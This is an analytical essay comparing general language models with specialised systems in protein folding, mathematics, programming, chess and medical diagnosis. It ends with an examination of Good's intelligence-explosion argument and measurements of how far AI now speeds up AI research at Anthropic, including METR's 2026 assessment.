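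But a hundred mathematicians could get through the same list in less than a year, so this kind of superiority falls far short of the threshold set by Genewein and colleagues, which compares a machine with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. Some of the speed also comes from equipment that people could use. Smith describes GPT-5 choosing experiments for an automated laboratory that tried 6,000 combinations in each round, while a researcher might try 20 or 30 in a good month. Much of that difference comes from the laboratory, so a fairer comparison would give human researchers the same laboratory and see whether they chose worse experiments.

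Since Smith wrote, the general part of these systems has become harder to describe as human-level, at least in mathematics. By October 2026, Bolton and colleagues could cite further Erdős problems and a proof that OpenAI had announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. If such results hold up, neither the equipment reply nor Smith's picture of an ordinary mind with a computer's memory fully accounts for them, because finding a proof that no one had been able to find takes more than a fast literature search.

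These advances came from training networks on text, not from making calculators better at arithmetic. Over more than three hundred years, engineers made calculating machines faster and cheaper, but the machines never became able to decide which sum a question called for. The computers that train language models are descended from those machines, but they are useful for training because they can run any program. A calculator's skill at sums didn't help models learn to read. Once models could read, developers could attach a calculator to them without changing the calculator. A pocket calculator from 1975 could have done the arithmetic in the school chairs example.

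## General models against specialised systems, 2020 to 2026

A language model can use a calculator for long multiplication, but in other fields it competes with specialised systems. In 2020 the specialised systems were usually better. GPT-3 could attempt almost any task set in words but did few of them well, while specialised programs held the records in chess, Go and protein structure prediction. By late 2026 general models had overtaken specialised ones in mathematics, but not in chess or protein structure prediction. In programming, a general model given further training for contests had outscored every human contestant.

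### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Laboratories can measure the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but a difficult protein can take years. Nobody can work out the shape in their head, so researchers judge prediction programs against laboratory measurements rather than human experts.

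DeepMind entered the second version of AlphaFold in CASP, a blind prediction contest, in 2020. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours.
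3. A neural network estimates how each pair of amino acids is placed and makes the estimates agree. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, A can't be far from C.
4. The last part of the network turns these estimates into coordinates, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is. The program then feeds the result back in and repeats the process a few times.

AlphaFold's median score at CASP was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 close to laboratory accuracy. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins.

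General language models have not taken over protein structure prediction. They are trained on a great deal of text about proteins, but they lack AlphaFold's training in turning sequences into coordinates, so a biologist who wants a structure from one does best to have it run AlphaFold as a tool. At CASP in 2024, the leading teams still built on AlphaFold's networks. But AlphaFold usually predicts one fixed shape, though many proteins move between several, and it can't identify which proteins are worth studying.

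### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the 2024 problems. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold.

AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in full. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's makers automatically translated mathematics into 80 million Lean statements for it to practise on. It learned to prove them by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and training strengthens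 whatever led to success. Lean's check of a proof played the same part as the result of a game in AlphaZero's training.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. It has a deduction engine, which lists everything that follows from the given facts, and a language model, which suggests adding a point or line to the diagram when the engine cannot complete the proof. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the language model might suggest joining the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This divides the triangle into two smaller ones whose sides match, so the engine can deduce that the angles are equal.

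*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system solves 84 per cent of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54 per cent for the first version. Its formal language can express only 88 per cent of the problems, so it solves about 95 per cent of those it can express. AlphaGeometry's language model may contribute less than it seems to. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a program that added points to the diagram at random solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry, and that a program that chose points by simple rules solved 28.

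People also translated the problems into formal language for the 2024 systems, which spent up to three days on some problems. Contestants get no such help and have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later Google DeepMind entered Deep Think, a version of its general model Gemini. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental general model, using graders it had recruited itself. Google DeepMind had given its model extra practice at mathematical proof, so the result does not show that a model can win gold without specialised training. But Deep Think could also do unrelated tasks such as summarising a lease, which AlphaProof could not. Specialised systems had not yet fallen behind. One of them, Aristotle, from the start-up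 Harmonic, also solved five problems, with proofs in Lean.

General models have since solved problems well beyond the level of school competitions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 test consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, the news site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The corrections may explain some of the rise but not most of it, because Epoch had found errors in fewer than half of all FrontierMath problems.

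The test requires only answers, and a model can sometimes reach a correct answer through an argument with gaps. A proof checked in Lean cannot have such gaps. But general models can also write proofs in Lean, so this advantage is not limited to specialised systems.

### Programming

Contestants in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) write programs to solve six problems worth a total of 600 points, and can submit up to 50 attempts at each. OpenAI built a system for the 2024 contest and later compared it with a more general model in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

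The contest system, o1-ioi, was OpenAI's general model o1 with further training on hard programming problems. The engineers also designed a procedure that divided each problem into its parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. The procedure then ran the programs on test inputs the model had written, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed, and submitted programs from the best-ranked groups.

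The later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the engineers submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. One of the useful techniques it learned in training, and often used, was to write a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

| System | Submissions per problem | Score at IOI 2024 |
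|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with the engineers' procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, without the procedure | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, on problems more recent than its training data. The comparison shows that the next general model soon cancelled out the advantage of specialising, but not that general training works better for the same effort, because o3 had more training than o1-ioi. On the contest site Codeforces, o1 was rated 1673. The specialised training and procedure raised that to 2214, and o3 reached 2724 without either.

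Specialisation had a better result in 2026. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe Ultra-CC, a general model from the chip company NVIDIA that they trained further on contest problems. They ran it unofficially during IOI 2026, under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. The system worked on each problem in five rounds. It wrote 200 programs in a round, submitted ten that differed widely from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round it wrote 1,000 programs. At its busiest it used 760 processors, far more than a contestant has.

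The contest training explains only a small part of this. On the 2025 problems, NVIDIA's general model scored 273 points with one attempt at each problem. Contest training raised that to 304, and the five rounds of submissions raised it to 502. A general model could also benefit from repeated attempts. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a gold-standard score on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b, achieved by generating many programs and selecting among them.

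The version of Ultra-CC that competed in 2026 was trained on solutions written by GLM-5.2, another general model. With one attempt per problem, GLM-5.2 won 66.0 per cent of the points on the 2025 contest, against 59.4 per cent for that version of Ultra-CC. Ficek and colleagues do not report how GLM-5.2 would have done in the 2026 contest with the same 50 submissions and processors.

The results support specialisation more strongly when computing power is scarce. A 30-billion-parameter model trained for contests scored 48.5 per cent on the 2025 problems, while the 550-billion-parameter general model used as the starting point for Ultra-CC scored 45.5 per cent.

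### Chess

General models have improved quickly at chess but are still far behind specialised programs. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest language model tested, o3 on a low setting, was rated about 758, only slightly above an average player. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) rated newer models from 32 games each against chess engines. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. The two studies used different scales, so the difference between their ratings does not measure progress exactly.

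On the scale that Bhaskar and his colleagues used, the median grandmaster has a rating of 2730. Stockfish reached 2838 when they allowed it to examine only 3,000 positions per move, which would have taken it a twenty-thousandth of a second at the speed it reached against AlphaZero. A player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400)).

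Even this restricted Stockfish is rated 637 points above Gemini (2838 against 2201), so it should score about 97.5 points in every 100 games between them. Gemini could avoid that result by running Stockfish as a tool, but then Stockfish would be choosing the moves.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built QUEEN by connecting a small language model to a specialised chess network, so that the language model could use the network's analysis of a position. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697 and could explain its moves in English. Without the chess network, an early version fell from 1782 to 514, the rating of a model that had lost every game. QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas, and scored its own explanations 3.61.

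General models have gained most in fields where people work in writing and a computer can check the results. A language model can write proofs and programs as it writes any other text, and developers can reward it for correct answers. Chess results are just as easy to check, but Stockfish can examine thousands of positions before a language model has written one word. Predicting protein structure is different because almost nothing people write helps a model learn where to place atoms.

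### Training on one subject and testing on others

Developers made general models good at mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning on those subjects. Such narrow training could also improve a model's other abilities, though neither AlphaZero nor the trials of chess lessons gave much reason to expect that.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of a small reasoning model on 40,000 problems each. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions from other subjects, then gave all three the same 16 tests. None improved by a statistically significant amount across the subjects it had not been trained on. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in the other subjects.

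These averages hide some transfer. Mathematics practice helped with programming, but neither subject helped with the tests of law, medicine and finance. The result also depended on the model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a model from Meta, it gained a small but significant 1.4 points in the other subjects.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much more transfer in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems:

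| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Imitation taught the model mathematics but damaged several of its other abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the model less because it builds on the model's own successful attempts. Measurements of the network's internal activity were consistent with this smaller change. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found a similar difference with the video game Snake. Reinforcement learning on the game improved the areas of mathematics closest to it, such as coordinates, while imitation of Snake games lowered mathematics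 scores by 9.7 per cent.

The two main experiments may disagree partly because their models started from different points. Hu's model had already learned to reason at length, while Huan's had hardly any training in answering questions. Huan's model scored 10 per cent on simple questions about a passage, which is very low for a model of its size. It may often have known the answer but failed to give it in the expected form, so some of its improvement may have come from learning how to present its answers.

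In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models trained by playing against themselves at noughts and crosses, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and a single round of betting. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although the training included no problems like those in the tests. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4 per cent.

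Poker does require some mathematics. Suppose a player must pay 1 chip to compete for a pot of 3 and expects to win one time in three. On average she gains

⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ of a chip,

so she should pay. Liu and colleagues found the models using the same kind of calculation in mathematics problems. But a three-card game can teach only so much, and a Llama model that already had training in following instructions gained just 2 points. Another model gained from the games even after earlier training in reasoning, so practice at setting out answers can't be the whole explanation.

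Later experiments also found transfer from games and puzzles. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model given extra training only on logic puzzles. After that training, it solved 36 per cent of a set of hard Olympiad mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16 per cent before. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave better results than training on one in six of nine tests.

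In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100 games. It scored 63.5 per cent on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning puzzles, which was higher than copies trained on mathematics or programming. This is weaker evidence for training on games than it seems, because the copy trained on mathematics had only 100 problems to practise on, and Reasoning Gym itself contains games.

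The models that master a task most completely do not improve most at others, as they should if narrow skill were turning into breadth. *Reasoning Core* (2026) measured how well a small model learned each of 95 tasks and how much that helped on a separate test of reasoning. Tasks the model learned partly helped most, and mastering a task completely brought no extra benefit. Puzzles on grids and boards helped least. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games remained poor at games but improved by 21.8 per cent in algebra.

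Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined twelve pairings in which a model was trained on one subject and tested on another. Nine showed an improvement, but training on writing database queries made a model worse at mathematics.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives the best clue to where the gains come from. Its models improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much when trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring their answers, as when trained on mathematics. Chat requests contain little mathematics, so this training probably drew out abilities the models had already learned from an enormous range of text.

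AlphaZero's chess network was trained on no text and gained no ability outside chess, whereas a language model can get better at algebra by practising a three-card game. Narrow practice therefore seems to draw on breadth a model already has more than it creates breadth. A stronger test would use the same games with models previously trained on a wide range of text, a little text or none.

### How uneven general models are

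GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of Epoch's research-level problems, but general models still play chess worse than a typical master. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected this jagged profile of abilities. The profile is hard to measure exactly because a model's score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the model.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on three versions of Craftax, a game of exploration and survival on nine floors. It earned 0.3 per cent of the possible reward when the game described the surroundings in words, 3.7 per cent when it showed pictures, and 11.4 per cent when it used a grid of text symbols laid out like a map. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the model seems to range from helpless to moderately capable depending on how the game is presented. With the grid and the most time to reason, it reached 15.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra reached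 51.4 per cent in a single game under the same conditions.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra twice. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for passing moves between model and game, which is the fairer comparison with other companies' models. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, which is better evidence of what Astra can do with help from its makers.

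Some weaknesses of this kind disappear within months, so a list of things models can't do is a poor guide to their limits. But the improvement from about 0.5 to 62.7 per cent came from different models, so it is weak evidence of whether any one of them could have learned to play well on its own.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published an essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the leading language models, despite their faults, could already handle a vast range of subjects, many kinds of task and several languages, and follow instructions for tasks their makers had not planned. They expected later generations to regard these models as the first examples of AGI, just as people now regard ENIAC, completed in 1945,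 as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that they had changed the meaning of the term. He thought a general intelligence should be about as resourceful and reliable as a person, and the models of 2023 still invented facts and failed at simple reasoning.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right about the breadth of language models. Their comparison with ENIAC is less helpful, because ENIAC had to be programmed for each task and a language model often doesn't. Marcus was right that a broad system can still make mistakes serious enough to get a person fired. Since general intelligence is a matter of degree, they could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it has enough general intelligence to qualify.

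The models have improved greatly since 2023, but the dispute continues. After GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that Marcus denied it was. The models no longer show many of the failures Marcus could cite in 2023, so his case now rests more on reliability. Sol's scores in Craftax give him some support, because most people who could play the game from a grid of symbols could also play it from a picture.

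Even if the claim is correct, it does not make these models superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which is a much higher standard than breadth.

### Superintelligence in one domain

Some companies deliberately aim for superhuman skill in one domain. In June 2025 Microsoft described a system for diagnosing illness as a step toward "medical superintelligence". Microsoft tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient and could ask questions and order tests, each at a price, before giving a diagnosis.

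Microsoft built a diagnostic system in which one language model plays five roles, including proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for mistakes. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, the system diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent.

The doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and search engines they would normally consult on difficult cases. They were also generalists, and cases like these would usually go to specialists. Every patient in the study was seriously ill, so the study could not measure how often the system would order needless tests for healthy people. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged these limits. The result is good evidence that the system can solve diagnostic puzzles, but it does little to show that the system would be a better doctor.

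In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued for specialised systems as part of what he called "humanist superintelligence". These would have superhuman skill in particular domains such as medicine. He thought they could bring most of the benefits people want from AI and would be easier to control than a machine with unlimited goals and freedom to act. Harmonic, which calls its aim "mathematical superintelligence", specialises because it wants answers that people can trust, and the proof assistant Lean can check a proof however it was found. LeCun and his co-authors prefer specialisation because they expect specialised systems to perform better.

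"Superintelligence" in these phrases has the weaker, domain-specific sense that Bostrom set aside. This usage is harmless as long as nobody assumes that a medical superintelligence would also be good at strategy or persuasion.

Suleyman's argument about safety is more plausible for some systems than for others. Microsoft's diagnostic system ran on o3, which can also write programs and discuss politics. On its own, o3 solved about 79 per cent of the cases, so most of the system's skill came from a general model. Diagnosis also requires more than medical facts. Interpreting a patient's remark that he has been off his food since the funeral, for example, requires some knowledge of funerals. The system's makers can allow it to do only medical work, but they or someone else could later remove that restriction. AlphaFold is more dependably narrow, because no change of instructions would enable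 it to write a letter.

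## AI research as the narrow skill that could lead to superintelligence, 2022 to 2026

AlphaFold will only ever predict protein structures, however good it becomes at it. A machine that was superhuman at AI research but hopeless at everything else might still build a general AI, because AI research produces AI systems.

### Good's argument with a weaker premise

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

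He also suggested giving the machine the equivalent of a calculator and a search engine, a large electronic computer and an expensive information-retrieval installation, since they would add little to the total cost. He expected its broader abilities to come from an artificial neural network that learned from experience and could use ordinary language.

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument relies on only one of them. It can therefore start from a narrower machine:

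1. A machine is better than any person at designing AI systems.
2. It designs a system that people could not have designed, or not as soon.
3. That system is better still at designing AI systems, so it repeats the step.
4. Eventually one of these machines designs a system with general intelligence far above the human level.

The machine in step 1 might be unable to play chess or hold a conversation, but it could still design a machine that can. Designers often lack the skills of the things they design. For example, none of the people who built AlphaGo could have beaten Lee Sedol at Go.

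However, the weaker premise leaves more to prove. Good's first machine already had general intelligence, but in this argument, general intelligence has to appear at step 4. Steps 1 to 3 could produce machines that keep getting better at designing one another without improving at anything else.

Step 3 also requires an AI to get better at designing AI programs. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in days but did not get better at designing Go programs. DeepMind's engineers wrote its learning procedure, which did not change during training.

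Even granting all this, "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if improvements become harder to find, or if something other than design ability slows the work. Suppose each machine works 10 per cent faster than the one before, but each improvement takes twice as much work as the previous one. Each generation then takes about 1.8 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though every machine is better than its predecessor.

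### Whether AI research is a narrow skill

Writing and correcting code is a large part of AI research, and a computer can check much of that work. The rest is harder to check. Suppose a researcher tries a new training method and her model's score rises by two points. The method may be better, she may have been lucky, or some of the test questions may have been in the training data. She has to judge which explanation is likely and whether finding out is worth another week on expensive chips. Her judgement may depend on statistics, the details of the hardware and what people want from the model.

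AI systems have taken over the coding in AI research faster than the judgement. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can write or update code on their own for an hour or more, but that people still have to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as genuine progress. The newest model the article mentions dates from November 2025, so the article is weaker evidence about models from late 2026.

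Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI to help most with work whose results are quick and cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with inventing a new basic network design, which researchers may be able to judge only after a long and costly training run.

Codex and Claude Code run on general language models, which can already write English, do statistics and perform many other tasks. Their performance is therefore poor evidence about the machine in step 1, which is good only at AI research. That machine would at least have to read papers and understand what its users wanted from a model, so it would not be very narrow.

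### What specialised systems have contributed to computing

Specialised systems have improved small parts of computing, such as the multiplication of matrices, or grids of numbers, which accounts for most of the work of running a neural network. The standard method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, so using his method on the grid, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

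In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor applied AlphaZero's method to the search for such shortcuts, treating it as a one-player game in which fewer multiplications earn a better score. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 grids with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. It also found procedures suited to particular chips, which DeepMind reported were 10 to 20 per cent faster on large grids than the usual ones. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer cut its 96 multiplications for 5 × 5 grids to 95.

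In 2023 DeepMind described AlphaDev, a system that searched for faster ways to sort lists. Its routines were up to 70 per cent faster on very short lists but only about 1.7 per cent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

AlphaEvolve (2025) is less specialised, because Google DeepMind built it around its general Gemini models. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which Google DeepMind presented as the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years. Critics pointed to a method from 1970 that needs only 46, but it assumes that a × b equals b × a. This is false when a and b are themselves grids, so the 1970 method does not work on blocks as Strassen's does. Mathematicians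 soon found a method that also uses 48 multiplications but avoids complex numbers.

Google reports that AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity through better scheduling. It made one important routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

The dispute over chip placement is more serious. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the parts of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. A group at the University of California, San Diego tried to reproduce the work and found that commercial software and an older search technique generally did better. Google replied that the group had skipped the program's preliminary training and used far less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper after complaints and let it stand, with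 an addendum. Google says the program's layouts for one recent chip used 6.2 per cent less wiring than its experts' layouts, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

All these gains are small compared with ordinary progress in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, researchers match AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain in less than four days. Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. If a routine already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

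### How improvement could feed on itself

Small gains could still matter if each one made the next easier to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research. Doubling the efficiency of their software would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which would double research effort. In this toy model, whether each gain makes the next easier depends on r, the number of further doublings of efficiency that come from each doubling of effort.

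With r = 0.7, the first doubling leads to 0.7 of a doubling, which leads to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 doublings,

or about a tenfold improvement. With r at 1 or above, the steps never shrink and the total has no limit.

| Total doublings | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 rounds | 1.7 | 2 | 2.2 |
| After 5 rounds | 2.8 | 5 | 7.4 |
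| After 10 rounds | 3.2 | 10 | 26.0 |
| In the end | 3.3 | no limit | no limit |

In the toy model, progress stops completely below the threshold of 1 because the model counts only progress from extra effort. In the fuller model by Cunningham and colleagues, constant effort keeps producing improvements, so progress below the threshold slows instead of stopping.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If effort has tripled every year, r is about 0.8 if efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, 1 if it grew threefold, and about 2.1 if it grew tenfold. Researchers have published estimates of efficiency growth at all three rates, though they did not all measure the same part of the training process. The evidence therefore does not settle whether r is above or below 1.

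An r above 1 would not be enough to sustain the feedback either, because AI systems do not yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two more numbers: how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly capability responds to more efficient software. If r is 1.2 and the other two are 0.9 and 0.8, the product is about 0.86, which is below 1, so the feedback cannot sustain itself.

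The toy model's largest omission is computing power for experiments. A bakery with one oven can test perhaps ten new recipes a day, however many cooks it has. Better cooks help by choosing more promising recipes, but they still have to wait for the oven. Similarly, doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the number of chips they can experiment on. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

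The model also treats software as one thing. Suppose training has two stages that each cost £1 million, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from £2 million to £1.1 million, but even making it free would leave £1 million to pay. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while, then stalls until someone improves the other stage. Revenue from better AI could counteract this by paying for more chips.

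The most important distinction Cunningham and colleagues make for the weakened version of Good's argument is between "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI software, and "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI development. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at making AI software efficient while improving much more slowly at running a hospital, particularly if broad abilities depend on data that is hard to get. In that case, steps 1 to 3 would happen without step 4. They admit that this clean division is a simplification, and that progress at easily checked tasks might eventually spread to others.

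### Measurements of AI research automation

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and "we are not there yet". Much of the evidence about how close AI companies are to this point comes from the companies themselves.

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from zero to five, and means that AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached the fifth level, full autonomy. The company worked out the figures from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method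 for producing such figures and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The figure measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If those tasks once took 26 per cent of the staff's time and now took none, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Speeding up one step can also create a backlog at the next. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

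Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the claim, and that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and staff.

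METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

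Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the claim on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A document dated the day before had said that the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the research is heading.

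METR's estimate is the best available, but it has several weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

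In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, it would not contradict a figure near two for the company. If people work twelve times as fast on half of a job and no faster on the other half, the job takes

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54

of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

In September, before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. For it to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, but they put the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent. Compounded over ten points, a 9 per cent gain makes researchers 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for a 15 per cent gain. The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation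 from engineers' reported productivity, and they thought the true figure had been rising.

METR's result does not refute theirs. They call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with no growth in staff or computing power, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing, although not faster than before. A company can also double its pace once and stay there, so evidence of self-sustaining feedback would have to show the speed-up continuing to increase without more chips or people. Anthropic's estimates did rise during the autumn, from at least 1.5 for one model to 1.7 for another, before METR arrived at 1.9. But METR said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models, so these numbers do not show a simple trend.

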